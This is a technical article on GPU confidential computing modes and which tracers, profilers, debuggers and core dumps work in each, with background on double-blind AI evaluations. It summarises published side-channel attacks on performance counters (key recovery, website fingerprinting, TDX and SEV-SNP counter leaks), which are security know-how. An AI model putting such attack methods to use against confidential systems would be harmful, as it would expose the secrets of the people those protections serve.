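# Profiling, debugging and logging in GPU confidential computing mode

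## GPU confidential computing and the tools it restricts

GPU confidential computing lets a GPU work on code and data that the machine's operator can neither read nor alter. Ordinary encryption protects data on disk or in transit, but a processor must decrypt data to compute on it, and anyone who controls the machine can usually copy it then. To prevent this, confidential computing hardware seals off part of the machine's memory and signs a report of what is running there, which a remote party can check before sending anything secret. Intel and AMD built this into CPUs first. NVIDIA brought it to GPUs in 2023 with the Hopper-generation H100 and continued it in the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. The protection also disables or limits many of the tools programmers use to find out why a GPU program failed or runs slowly.

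In outside testing of AI models, developers rarely hand over a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up), and evaluators do not want developers to see their test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot that kept both secret. AVERI, a research institute, ran unpublished prompts against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary Google model, on a protected H100 in Google's cloud, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own prompts. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute had used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

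When a GPU job crashes or runs slowly, a researcher would normally rerun it under a profiler and look at the timeline. On a B200 in confidential computing mode, that timeline is incomplete. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's timeline tool, starts normally but turns off its recording of GPU activity. They also found that CUDA events, which are normally used to time GPU work, can return negative durations. When the Brussels think tank Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, with added code that copies out its internal activations, the work took about a third longer with confidential computing on than with it off. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, traced most of the slowdown by changing one part of the configuration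 at a time. They work for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the hosting, and Pour Demain has reported the work in a separate technical brief.

### One job, from boot to result

The job runs in a virtual machine (VM). Normally the hypervisor, the host software that runs VMs, can read everything in their memory. In a confidential VM, the CPU blocks outside access to that memory and encrypts it with a temporary key that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's GPU protection works only with one of them.

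The VM gets its GPU by passthrough, so no other customer shares the chip. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) defines passthrough as the host assigning one or more whole physical GPUs to one VM, with only the NVIDIA driver inside that VM using them.

Before the VM starts, the host operator chooses the GPU's mode and resets the GPU so that the choice takes effect. NVIDIA, in its introduction to confidential computing on the H100, names three modes:

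- CC-Off is ordinary operation, with no confidential computing features active.
- Production mode (CC-On) activates every protection and disables the performance counters, which are hardware registers that count events such as memory accesses or executed instructions.
- Developer-tools mode (CC-DevTools) follows the same workflow as production mode, but "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled".

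Hopper systems also offer Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs to one confidential VM. It encrypts traffic between the GPUs and the CPU but not traffic between the GPUs themselves. Blackwell's multi-GPU mode encrypts both. Because the host operator sets the mode, a researcher inside the VM cannot turn the counters back on to investigate a problem.

After the reset, the GPU checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, wipes its memory and turns on a firewall before it opens the PCIe connection to the CPU. The firewall blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory and hides most of the control and status registers that a server administrator could otherwise read over PCIe. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of these registers on an H100. The scan read the whole 16 MB register window in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, first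 with confidential computing off and then with it on. With it off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 fields still held a readable value. Host-side monitoring that depends on these registers therefore gets very little data. NVIDIA has not published what most of the remaining fields mean, so the scan does not settle whether exposing them is harmless.

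The NVIDIA driver now loads inside the VM and agrees on a shared secret with the GPU. The two sides derive separate keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100: 32 for bulk copies, six for the processor that handles secure submission of work, and six for the GPU System Processor, a small on-chip controller that manages the GPU. Two of the last six are used only for reports of memory faults, which become important when a program crashes.

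Nothing secret should enter the VM before attestation. Each GPU holds a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this key and from measurements of its firmware, and signs a report with the second key. The report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A verifier confirms that the signature traces back to NVIDIA's root certificate, checks with an NVIDIA service that no certificate has been revoked, and compares the hashes with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. A mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If every check passes, the user can switch the GPU to ready and CUDA programs (programs written for NVIDIA's computing platform) can start.

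That attestation report covers only the GPU. The CPU produces a separate report that covers the software in the VM, and it is sensible to require both. In the OpenShift set-up that Red Hat published in May 2026, a key server releases decryption keys only after both the CPU and the GPU pass attestation. The evidence also includes the GPU's mode, so a model owner can refuse to send weights to a GPU in developer-tools mode.

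The weights then arrive in the VM over an encrypted network connection. The GPU cannot read them there, because the CPU blocks all devices from the VM's private memory. So the driver encrypts the weights in private memory and writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, which is shared memory that the host can also see. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has tampered with it, and decrypts it into the protected region of its own memory. Results return by the reverse process. A newer method encrypts the PCIe link and makes the bounce buffer unnecessary, but it needs a compatible CPU as well as a Blackwell GPU.

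This detour causes most of the slowdown on a single GPU. Data in GPU memory is unencrypted behind the firewall, so the GPU computes at almost full speed. On a B300, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) records 1,570 trillion operations per second for a large matrix multiplication in confidential mode, against 1,574 trillion without it. Transfers from CPU to GPU fell from 55.48 to 11.26 gigabytes per second. Confidential mode therefore hardly slows a job that loads its weights once and then stays on the GPU, but it adds a delay each time a job goes back to the CPU.

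If a kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) accesses memory it should not, the GPU first writes the fault record to its protected region, where the CPU cannot read it. Gu and colleagues deliberately triggered such faults and traced the records. The GPU System Processor encrypts the record and copies it to shared memory, and the driver in the VM decrypts it. Crash information therefore reaches the VM in production mode. The host can see only a pointer that moves whenever the GPU logs a new fault, so it can tell that a fault occurred but not what kind.

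When the work is done, the host resets the GPU. The GPU's firmware then wipes its state and memory, and the session keys are lost. The same happens after a failed job, so any evidence that wasn't saved before the reset is lost too.

### Who must be kept from seeing what

Three parties have a stake in the job: the host operator, who runs the physical machine and the hypervisor; the model owner, who supplies the weights; and the researcher, who supplies the experiment. Commercial AI services are structured similarly, with a customer in place of the researcher. The security company Irregular points out that a cloud provider acting as host operator may itself want to be unable to read the data, because it can then assure the other two parties that it won't read their data without asking them to rely on its good behaviour.

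The design treats the host operator as a potential attacker who can control the host's operating system, hypervisor and boot firmware, record or alter traffic on the PCIe link, and try to load other firmware onto the GPU. The threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the memory inside. It also excludes denial of service, because the host operator can always cut the power or stop the VM. A job that vanishes without an error message may therefore not contain a bug.

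The host can also observe some of the traffic. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU System Processor but leaves their headers and queue positions in plaintext, and that a transfer's duration can suggest its size. An operator could use this information to track the timing of a job's activity, but not to read prompts or weights.

None of this hardware protects the model owner and the researcher from each other. Both are users of the same VM, and Trask and colleagues state that guarantees against a cloud provider do not by themselves protect two users from each other. Software inside the VM, which both parties have checked, has to separate them. In their design, the operating system has no keyboard, screen or SSH (remote login), the parties constrain what applications can send out, and code runs only after both sides have approved it. Whoever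 launches the VM gains only the ability to switch it off.

A researcher in such an environment cannot log in and attach a debugger, whatever mode the GPU is in. Adding a debugger is also difficult because attestation covers the software in the VM, so a new tool changes the measurements, and both parties would have to review and accept the result. The model owner would have reason to refuse, since a debugger that can read the program's memory can read the weights. Less direct information may also be off limits, because McCann-Sayles and Verma report that developers treat even the size of the weights and of the serving code as highly sensitive.

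The Gemini pilot shows how much these boundaries depend on the arrangement. Google owned the model and also ran the cloud, so the prompts had to stay hidden from Google in both roles. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts and that the evaluator could not see the weights. The technical report is more cautious about Google's role as cloud operator. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, and part of the code that ran the model was proprietary and could not be fully inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. The evaluators therefore trusted Google somewhat more than the full design would require.

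### Four kinds of diagnostic tool

The tools that programmers tend to call "profilers" or "debuggers" serve different purposes and use different sources of data, and production mode affects them differently.

| Kind of tool | Question it answers | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Tracer, such as Nsight Systems | When did each call, copy and kernel start and end? | A timeline |
| Kernel profiler, such as Nsight Compute | What was the GPU doing inside this kernel, and what held it up? | Counts and rates, normally from performance counters |
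| Debugger, such as CUDA-GDB | What do the variables and memory contain at this point in the program? | A live view of a paused program |
| Log or dump | What had the program done, and what state was it in when it failed? | Text messages, or a core dump: a file of the program's memory and registers |

When a job runs slowly, a tracer would show whether the GPU sits idle between kernels, waiting for the CPU. If it doesn't, a kernel profiler would show whether the kernels are held up waiting for data from memory. When a job crashes, the log is the natural place to start, because the error message usually distinguishes a lack of memory from an illegal access. A debugger or core dump can then help find the line of code responsible. Nsight Systems records GPU activity through CUPTI, an NVIDIA library for tracing and profiling tools, but Asad and Grunseid found this recording switched off. Tools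 that watch only the CPU side are less restricted. The two researchers could still trace system calls, and by placing a probe on the encryption library inside the VM, they counted 17,505 decryption calls while the GPU sent back 8.25 GiB of data.

That probe ran inside the confidential VM and did not show the host operator anything it decrypted. The CPU encrypts the memory that holds the buffers and output of any tool in the VM, as it does for the weights. Exposure begins when someone exports the output. In Red Hat's guide, for example, the user confirms that the GPU works by typing a command outside the confidential container and reading the program's messages in plain text: the number of elements it added, the launch of a kernel, and "Test PASSED". Those messages are harmless, but a prompt that the program had printed by mistake would have been exposed the same way. A core dump can expose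 more, because it contains whatever was in memory when the program crashed. The host operator cannot read the dump on a disk that the VM encrypts with its own keys, but can read an unencrypted copy in the operator's log store.

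## Which diagnostic tools work in each mode

In production mode, a researcher can still use ordinary CPU tools inside the VM, basic queries in nvidia-smi (NVIDIA's command-line status tool) and the program's own output. Developer-tools mode also allows GPU tracing and probably the debugger. Kernel profiling with performance counters has documented support only in CC-Off, although NVIDIA says the counters are enabled in developer-tools mode.

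In the table below, "documented" means that NVIDIA or the tool's maker has stated the result, and "observed" means that outside researchers tested it. "Unknown" means that neither the release notes nor the tests discussed in this section establish whether the tool works, though its own manual may. The observed results all come from one study by Asad and Grunseid, who used B200 GPUs with driver 595.71.05. NVIDIA's *Version 595.71.05(Linux)/596.36(Windows)* (2026) dates that driver to 28 April 2026.

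The PyTorch profiler times the operations in programs written in PyTorch, the machine-learning framework. Compute Sanitizer checks kernels for memory errors. DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager) is NVIDIA's service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs.

| Tool | CC-Off | Developer-tools mode | Production mode | Protected PCIe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nsight Systems | Works (documented) | Works, may crash at exit (documented) | Blocked (documented); starts, but without GPU tracing (observed) | Unsupported (documented) |
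| Nsight Compute | Works (documented) | Unsupported (documented) | Unsupported (documented) | Unsupported (documented) |
| CUPTI, tracing functions | Works (documented) | Works (documented) | Unsupported (documented); switched off (observed) | Unknown |
| CUPTI, profiling functions | Works (documented) | Returns an error (documented for CUDA 12.2) | Unsupported (documented) | Unknown |
| PyTorch profiler | Works (documented) | Unknown | Unknown; probably CPU side only | Unknown |
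| cuda-gdb | Works (documented) | Works (documented, but NVIDIA's notes conflict) | Unsupported (documented) | Unknown |
| Compute Sanitizer | Works (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPU core dumps | Works (documented) | Unknown; 2024 notes list support without naming a mode | Unknown, for the same reason | Unknown |
| nvidia-smi | Works (documented) | Unknown; probably as in production mode | Mode and firmware queries work (documented) | Mode and firmware queries work (documented) |
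| DCGM | Works (documented) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| CPU tools inside the VM | Work (documented) | Unknown; probably as in production mode | System-call tracing and library probes work (observed) | Unknown; probably as in production mode |

Even in CC-Off, the NVIDIA driver by default lets only administrators read performance counters, so a profiler that fails with a permission error may just need to run as root. Tracing on an ordinary server does not need permission to read the counters.

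### Tracing: CUPTI, Nsight Systems and the PyTorch profiler

CUPTI, which the other GPU tracers depend on, has the clearest rules. NVIDIA's *CUPTI Release Notes* list them under CUDA 12.2 Update 1. Two parts of the library work in developer-tools mode: the Callback API, which notifies a tool whenever the program calls a CUDA function, and the Activity API, which records when kernels and copies start and end. NVIDIA supports no part of CUPTI in full confidential mode and tells users to switch to developer-tools mode.

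When Asad and Grunseid tested Nsight Systems in production mode in 2026, it lost only its GPU tracing. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), however, names it as an example of a developer tool that firewalls block in confidential mode. The two accounts are compatible if the guide means only the GPU data, because Nsight Systems runs on the CPU and collects from several sources, and the GPU's firewall does not affect system calls inside the VM. Someone who took the guide literally would not install the tool and would miss a useful trace. Asad and Grunseid's trace showed the path from the CPU to the GPU System Processor as a series of ioctl calls (the system calls programs use to send requests to a driver), which let them locate the overhead of sending commands to the GPU.

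The two researchers had to turn on "GPU debug mode" to time individual kernel submissions. They do not define the term, but it is most likely developer-tools mode. The mode added its own overhead, so they used those runs only to find where the time was spent and measured throughput in separate runs.

Traces from developer-tools mode can mislabel memory transfers. Programs often request pinned host memory, which is CPU memory that the operating system will not move, so that the GPU can read it directly. Confidential computing cannot allow that direct access, so the driver substitutes managed memory, which it moves between CPU and GPU as needed. NVIDIA warns that CUPTI then records the request as one for managed memory, and records any copy that uses the resulting pointer as a copy from one GPU location to another, wherever the data was. A researcher looking for slow CPU-to-GPU transfers could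 therefore find none in the trace even when they occurred.

The timestamps may also be coarser than on an ordinary Blackwell server. Blackwell GPUs have hardware that records when kernels start and end, which is more accurate than the older software method and should slow the program less. NVIDIA excluded confidential computing when it introduced this feature in CUDA 12.8. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for Nsight Systems 2026.6.1 exclude only "some" confidential configurations, but they also exclude virtual machines, so a confidential VM will probably use the software method. Nsight Systems may switch to that method automatically, and its Diagnostics Summary page shows which one it used.

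The same notes describe a crash specific to developer-tools mode. If the traced program uses libcrypto, OpenSSL's encryption library, Nsight Systems may crash as the program exits and lose any unsaved trace data. Many programs load libcrypto for network connections, so this could happen often. The simplest fix is to call `cudaDeviceSynchronize` just before the program exits, which makes Nsight Systems save all the data it has. Someone who cannot edit the program can end the recording early instead, for example with the `--duration` option.

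The PyTorch profiler gets its GPU timings from CUPTI, so it should show GPU activity in developer-tools mode but only CPU activity in production mode. A table of operator times would still appear in production mode, but it would measure how long the CPU took to issue each operation. This is inferred from CUPTI's rules, not from a published test.

### Kernel profiling and the disputed counters

According to NVIDIA's introduction to the H100's modes, developer-tools mode exists so that developers can profile and trace their code. Someone replying in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?* wrote that the mode opens the performance counters profilers need. These sources suggest that Nsight Compute should work in this mode.

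NVIDIA's *Nsight Compute Release Notes* rule it out. The known issues for version 2026.4 exclude profiling while the GPU is in "any Confidential Computing mode", with no exception for developer-tools mode. The CUPTI notes point the same way. NVIDIA lists four CUPTI interfaces that return an error in developer-tools mode:

- The Profiling API reads counter values for a kernel or a stretch of the program.
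- The PC Sampling API notes at intervals which instruction the GPU is executing, and so finds the slow lines of a kernel.
- The SASS Metrics API counts events for each machine instruction.
- The Checkpoint API saves and restores the GPU's state so that a profiler can run the same kernel several times. Profilers need this because the hardware cannot collect every counter in one pass.

The most likely explanation is that the GPU leaves the counters open in developer-tools mode, but NVIDIA has not made its profilers work with them there. The release notes are a better guide than the forum reply to whether the profilers will work, because they cover the specific tools and one set is recent. The forum reply was about the more general question of whether production mode was available at all, and it did not report a test of Nsight Compute.

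CUPTI's status is uncertain because the list of failing interfaces dates from CUDA 12.2. NVIDIA has since added two ways of reading counters, PM Sampling in CUDA 12.6 and the Range Profiling API in 12.6 Update 2, and has deprecated the old Profiling API. The release notes contain no confidential-mode rule for either new method. A researcher willing to write a small CUPTI program could try them in developer-tools mode. Anyone who needs Nsight Compute should plan to reproduce the slow kernel on a GPU in CC-Off, with substitutes for any secret weights or data.

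### Debuggers, memory checkers and core dumps

According to NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual, the debugger gained support for confidential computing "with devtools mode" in CUDA 12.2. Two CUDA releases later, NVIDIA (2024) wrote in the release notes for driver R550 that the developer tools supported only profiling. Those notes list Nsight Systems' CUDA trace, CUPTI and GPU crash dumps as supported, and cuda-gdb as unsupported.

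The R550 notes do not name the mode they describe. They contradict the CUPTI notes if they describe production mode, where the CUPTI notes rule out CUPTI, and they contradict the debugger's manual if they describe developer-tools mode. NVIDIA may have changed the rules between releases without recording it, or one of the documents was wrong. In the August 2025 notes for driver R580, NVIDIA (2025) removed the line about debuggers but did not say that they now work. The manual is the more specific source, and its edition for CUDA 12.6 still has the entry, so cuda-gdb probably works in developer-tools mode. No source lists it as working in production mode.

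It is less clear which modes support core dumps. The "GPU crash dump" in the R550 notes could be the core-dump file that cuda-gdb opens or some other crash report, because NVIDIA does not define the term there. The cuda-gdb manual explains how to turn on core dumps but gives no rule for using them in confidential mode. NVIDIA also offers a "lightweight" core dump and one that the user can trigger without waiting for a crash, so testing one kind would not necessarily show whether the others work. Gu and colleagues showed that records of memory faults reach the VM in production mode. This makes a core dump plausible, but it would also need the contents of the GPU's registers and memory, which the fault records do not include.

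Compute Sanitizer replaced cuda-memcheck in CUDA 12.0. When it finds an error, it can write a core dump that cuda-gdb can open. It works mainly by inserting checks into the kernel's code rather than by reading performance counters, so losing the counters would not by itself stop it. It would still need to be tested in both confidential modes, which may not meet its other requirements.

### Status monitors and CPU tools

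NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives two commands for checking a machine's set-up. `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q` reports the confidential computing mode, and `nvidia-smi -q` reports the firmware version, among other details. The template covers machines in production mode and Protected PCIe.

GPU utilization readings are also available in production mode, but they can mislead. Asad and Grunseid found that after running several programs at once, a GPU could remain in a bad state in which it showed 100% utilization and drew more power while doing less work. In one early run, this made the overhead of confidential computing appear to be 16% on a workload where it was actually 2%, so they began rebooting before each measurement. DCGM probably has the same weakness, since it reports the same kind of reading. Some of its more detailed metrics depend on performance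 counters and would presumably be unavailable in production mode.

CPU tools inside the VM are the most dependable because the GPU's mode does not control them, but they can mislead a researcher who monitors the wrong place. For example, Linux has a tracepoint (a built-in hook for tracing tools) that fires when data passes through the kernel's own bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid found that in a confidential VM it fires for virtual disk and network traffic but never for the GPU, because the NVIDIA driver manages separate buffers. Someone who relied on that tracepoint would wrongly conclude that no data was reaching the GPU. Asad and Grunseid's probe on the encryption library did detect the GPU's traffic.

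Diagnostic tools must also be present in the VM to be useful. NVIDIA's template for confidential containers specifies a "distroless" guest operating system, which lacks the usual shell and package manager, so whoever builds the image would have to include any tracer beforehand.

### Driver versions and platforms

The R580 notes of August 2025 appear to be the latest in NVIDIA's series on confidential computing drivers, so the rules for later drivers have to be gathered from the notes for each tool. Those notes show little change. NVIDIA's announcement of Nsight Systems 2025.2.1 lists "NVIDIA Confidential Compute support improvements" without describing them, and Nsight Compute was still excluded in version 2026.4, which supports CUDA 13.5.

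In CUDA 12.9, NVIDIA added a CUPTI record that timestamps each stage of an encryption key change. The driver may occasionally replace the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, and the affected channels accept no new work while it does so. An ordinary timeline shows this as an unexplained pause, which a tool can use the record to label correctly. It is unclear why NVIDIA added this feature to CUPTI, which it does not support in production mode. Perhaps developer-tools mode changes keys too, or perhaps CUPTI has gained some production support that the notes do not mention. The record would not be useful on Blackwell or in Protected PCIe, since NVIDIA stated in the R580 notes that key changes were unsupported there.

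The driver version also limits which tool versions are safe to use. Outside confidential computing, a program built with a newer CUDA release can often run on an older driver through minor version compatibility or forward compatibility. NVIDIA lists both as unsupported in confidential computing mode, so a researcher can't count on a newer CUDA toolkit to add a missing profiler feature. It is safer to use the tools from the CUDA release that NVIDIA pairs with the driver, which is 12.4 for R550 and 13.0 for R580.

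Protected PCIe has the fewest documented options. NVIDIA says it became generally available with CUDA 12.8 and driver R570, and it exists only on Hopper. The R580 notes exclude "developer tools such as NVIDIA Nsight for profiling" from it. This wording clearly covers both Nsight profilers, but it is unclear whether it also covers cuda-gdb or a program that calls CUPTI directly.

Programs can also behave differently in the single-GPU mode and Protected PCIe. According to the operations guide, two processes can share GPU memory through CUDA's inter-process functions in the single-GPU mode but not in Protected PCIe, while direct access from one GPU to another works only in Protected PCIe. A test that passes on a single protected H100 may therefore fail on a machine with eight because of the change in mode, even if the program and the tool have no bugs.

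These rules may not apply to Blackwell's multi-GPU mode. The R580 notes listed a temporary limit of one GPU per VM outside Protected PCIe. NVIDIA has since described confidential computing across up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran such a configuration on the April 2026 driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists confidential computing as supported on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nsight Compute has supported Rubin GPUs since version 2026.3, but it excludes confidential modes on all GPUs. How the other tools behave on a protected Rubin GPU is unknown. These findings are specific to NVIDIA's hardware and driver, so they can't be used to predict which tools would work on another company's confidential accelerator.

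### Who can change the mode

Only someone who controls the host can change the GPU's mode. In an example workflow from NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, the cloud provider supplies a VM that is already set up, and the tenant does not deal with the GPU's mode.

How much a researcher can change depends on what they rent. NVIDIA's documentation distinguishes three arrangements:

- A tenant who controls the whole host can switch the GPU to developer-tools mode, because the tenant's own administrators run the host software.
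- A tenant who controls only the VM can choose which tools to install in it but has to ask the provider for a different mode.
- A tenant who controls only a container has to work within the policy that the platform enforces, and may not be able to add tools after the container has started.

In NVIDIA's confidential containers design, a team cannot set aside one GPU on a production server for debugging, because the design's *Release Notes* require every GPU on the host to be configured for confidential computing. NVIDIA's template labels the machines in such a cluster either "on" or "ppcie", neither of which means developer-tools mode. A team that expects to debug should therefore arrange a second machine in advance and ask the provider whether it offers developer-tools mode.

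### First checks on a new machine

With so many cells unknown, it is worth testing the tools before a real job fails. A tiny test program, such as one kernel that adds two lists of numbers, is a better choice than a large model because GPU tracing needs some GPU memory for itself. NVIDIA warns that tracing a program that has already taken all the GPU memory may fail or break the program. Some of NVIDIA's sample programs are also unsuitable as tests because they use features that confidential mode does not allow. The R580 notes list several that are expected to fail, including `simpleStream` and `simpleTexture`.

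1. Confirm the mode with `nvidia-smi conf-compute -q`, and compare it with the attestation result. A GPU in developer-tools mode fails attestation, so a pass means that the GPU is not in that mode, whatever the provider has promised.

2. Record the driver and firmware versions, and look them up in NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, which shows the combinations that NVIDIA supports for each mode. A post in the forum thread describes an H800 set to production mode, on which the driver failed with an "invalid data" error while it was loading. No diagnostic tool will work on top of a driver in that condition.

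3. Check that persistence mode is on. This setting keeps the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU. Without it, NVIDIA explains, the driver shuts down after the last program exits and destroys the session keys, and the GPU refuses a new session until a reset. The first tool tested would then work and the second would fail, for a reason that has nothing to do with either.

4. Run the test program with no tool attached. In production mode someone has to switch the GPU to ready first. Developer-tools mode does this automatically, so a script that works there can fail in production at its first CUDA call.

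5. Run the program again under each tool, one at a time. NVIDIA warns that a program which uses CUPTI itself cannot run under Nsight Systems, Nsight Compute or cuda-gdb. Recent versions of Nsight Systems relax this, but only with a special setting and a new enough driver. The PyTorch profiler counts as a use of CUPTI and should be off while the others are under test.

A tool may start and exit cleanly and still not work. Nsight Systems works if the kernel appears on the GPU's part of the timeline; in production mode, the tool produces a report without it. Nsight Compute 2026.4 warns explicitly if it collected no kernel launches. For cuda-gdb, a successful test is stopping inside the kernel and printing a variable. A program that calls CUPTI directly can use `cuptiProfilerDeviceSupported` to check which profiling interfaces the configuration supports, without provoking an error. Testing core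 dumps requires a second kernel that deliberately writes outside its memory, with the environment variable `CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION` set to 1. This test is best run last in case the crash disturbs the GPU.

If a tool fails, running the same test on a similar machine in CC-Off mode shows whether confidential computing is the cause. The comparison should also run in a VM with the same driver, because Nsight Systems' hardware tracing is unavailable in all virtual machines, confidential or not. Other common causes are counter permissions and seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the system calls a program may make. Nsight Systems traces CUDA by loading its own code into the program, and if the program uses seccomp, that code can make forbidden calls and cause Linux to kill the process.

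## Why counters, timers and debuggers are shut off

NVIDIA disables performance counters in production mode because someone who reads them may be able to work out what the GPU is processing. Nertney (2023) gave this reason in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* when the feature launched, and Nertney and Mandakolathur repeated it for Blackwell. A counter holds only a number of events, never a prompt or a weight. But if a secret changes the work a program does, it also changes the count, and an observer who knows the program can infer the secret from the count. Security researchers call this kind of indirect leak a side channel.

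Suppose a program signs messages with a secret four-bit key, 1011, processing the key one bit at a time. For each bit, it squares a number, which takes 100 instructions. If the bit is 1, it also multiplies, which takes another 100. The four squarings and three multiplications take 700 instructions in total. An observer who reads the instruction counter once, at the end, learns that three of the four bits are 1, which cuts the possible keys from sixteen to four. An observer who reads it after every bit sees it rise by 200, 100, 200 and 200, and learns the whole key.

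How much a counter leaks therefore depends on how often someone can read it as well as on what it counts.

### *Rendered Insecure* and the administrator rule

Until 2019, any program on a shared NVIDIA GPU could normally read performance counters. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) showed that one program could use them to spy on another. The spy ran with an ordinary user's privileges and could read only the counters for its own kernels. But the two programs competed for the same caches, memory and arithmetic units. Whenever the victim used the cache, it pushed out some of the spy's data, and the spy's count of cache misses went up.

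In the experiment closest to AI, the victim was training a small neural network. The spy ran several hundred short kernels that together kept different parts of the cache and different arithmetic units busy, and it recorded a set of counter values after each one. The researchers varied the width of the network's input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons, made ten recordings at each width, and trained classifiers to recognise the width from the recordings. The best classifier reached a precision of 88.6%. This result is narrower than the abstract's phrase "internal parameters" suggests, because the classifier recovered only the width of the input layer, choosing among widths it had seen in training, and no weights.

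In a second experiment, the spy used the counters to identify which of 200 popular websites someone was viewing, with 93% precision, against 0.5% for guessing. Without counters, it still reached about 90% precision by tracking how the amount of free GPU memory, which any program could check, changed as a page loaded. The same memory readings revealed when someone pressed each key while typing a password, with an error of about 6 milliseconds.

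NVIDIA (2018) scored the flaw at 2.2 out of 10, or low severity. Ubuntu's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018) lists it at 5.5, or medium, and notes that an attacker needs a local account on the machine. NVIDIA fixed it by restricting the counters to administrators, who can lift the restriction. It applies from driver 418.43 on Linux and 419.17 on Windows, according to NVIDIA's *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, a help page named after the error that ordinary users now see.

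Driver R610 divides the permission into three. `profiler-context` lets a user profile within a single GPU context, which is roughly one program's session on the GPU. `profiler-device` extends this to the whole device, and `trace-device` allows hardware tracing. An administrator can grant `profiler-context` alone, but even that may be unsafe on a shared GPU, because the 2018 spy program needed to read only its own counters.

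The rule also assumes that the administrator is trustworthy. In confidential computing, the host's administrator is the potential attacker, and a tenant with root access inside the VM would pass the check. So NVIDIA moved the restriction from the driver into the GPU hardware, which keeps every performance counter disabled while production mode is on.

### Attacks since 2018

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used GPU counters to infer what people typed on Android phones. Each key press made the phone redraw part of the screen, and each redraw changed the counters differently. The attack correctly inferred more than 80% of the login details users entered.

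The NVBleed attacks of 2025 exploited NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection between GPUs, which has its own performance counters. The researchers worked on a local server with P100 GPUs and a Google Cloud machine with eight V100s. Both GPU models predate NVIDIA's confidential computing. In one attack, a spy program polled the link counters to identify which application was running at the same time in the same VM. The researchers also built two covert channels, in which a program on one GPU deliberately signals to a program on another. One channel used the link counters. The other used contention, the delays caused by competing traffic, and carried 70.59 kilobits per second with an error rate of 4.78%. Disabling the link counters would stop the first channel but not the second.

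None of those victims used confidential computing. *CounterSEVeillance*, by Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues, describes an attack by a hypervisor on its own fully patched confidential VM, running on an AMD processor with SEV-SNP. Of the 335 kinds of CPU event the researchers examined, the hypervisor could observe 228 while the VM was running. To read the counters often enough, they used a timer to interrupt the VM after each instruction. This let them take readings on a real machine as the observer in the earlier example does, after every bit.

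Using only instruction and branch counts, Gast and colleagues recovered ten out of ten 4,096-bit RSA keys, each from a single signature and in under eight minutes. They also found six-digit login codes in an average of 31.1 guesses, out of a million possible codes. Their work showed that the counts depend on a VM's data as well as its code. AMD had left this kind of monitoring out of its threat model, reasoning that a VM's data is secret but its code usually isn't. AMD confirmed the findings and planned to virtualize the counters as protection.

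Intel's TDX already had such a protection, which swaps the counters when a VM starts and stops running so that the host never sees the VM's counts. *Telescope* describes a way around it. One physical CPU core often works as two logical cores that share hardware, and an attacker on one can read a counter that includes work done by a protected VM on the other. The attack recovered a 2,048-bit RSA key with less than one bit of error on average.

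| Attack | Counters used | Who read them | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues | GPU | An ordinary program sharing the GPU | Did not exist yet on GPUs |
| Yang and colleagues | Phone GPU | Software on the phone | Off |
| NVBleed | Links between GPUs | A program in the same VM | Not available on those GPUs |
| Gast and colleagues | AMD CPU | The hypervisor | On (SEV-SNP) |
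| *Telescope* | Intel CPU | An attacker on the neighbouring logical core | On (TDX) |

None of these attacks read the counters of a GPU in confidential mode. This is expected if the ban works, so it is little evidence of whether the ban is necessary. The two CPU attacks matter to GPU users because the confidential VM that uses a protected GPU holds the prompts and the keys for GPU traffic, and turning off the GPU's counters does not affect the CPU's counters. Gast and colleagues did not attack the code that encrypts GPU traffic, so how much it leaks through CPU counters is an open question.

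### Debuggers and timers

A debugger reads memory and registers directly, without a side channel, so the GPU closes the routes by which the host could attach one. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe two. JTAG, a hardware port that engineers use to debug chips, is off whenever the GPU is in confidential mode. The baseboard management controller, a small separate computer through which technicians manage a server remotely, can normally read a good deal of information about the GPU, including its performance counters. In confidential mode it can check only whether the card is healthy. CPUs have a similar rule. The processor disables its usual single-stepping and hardware breakpoints for a protected VM unless the VM is in debug mode, so Gast and colleagues had to use timer interrupts instead.

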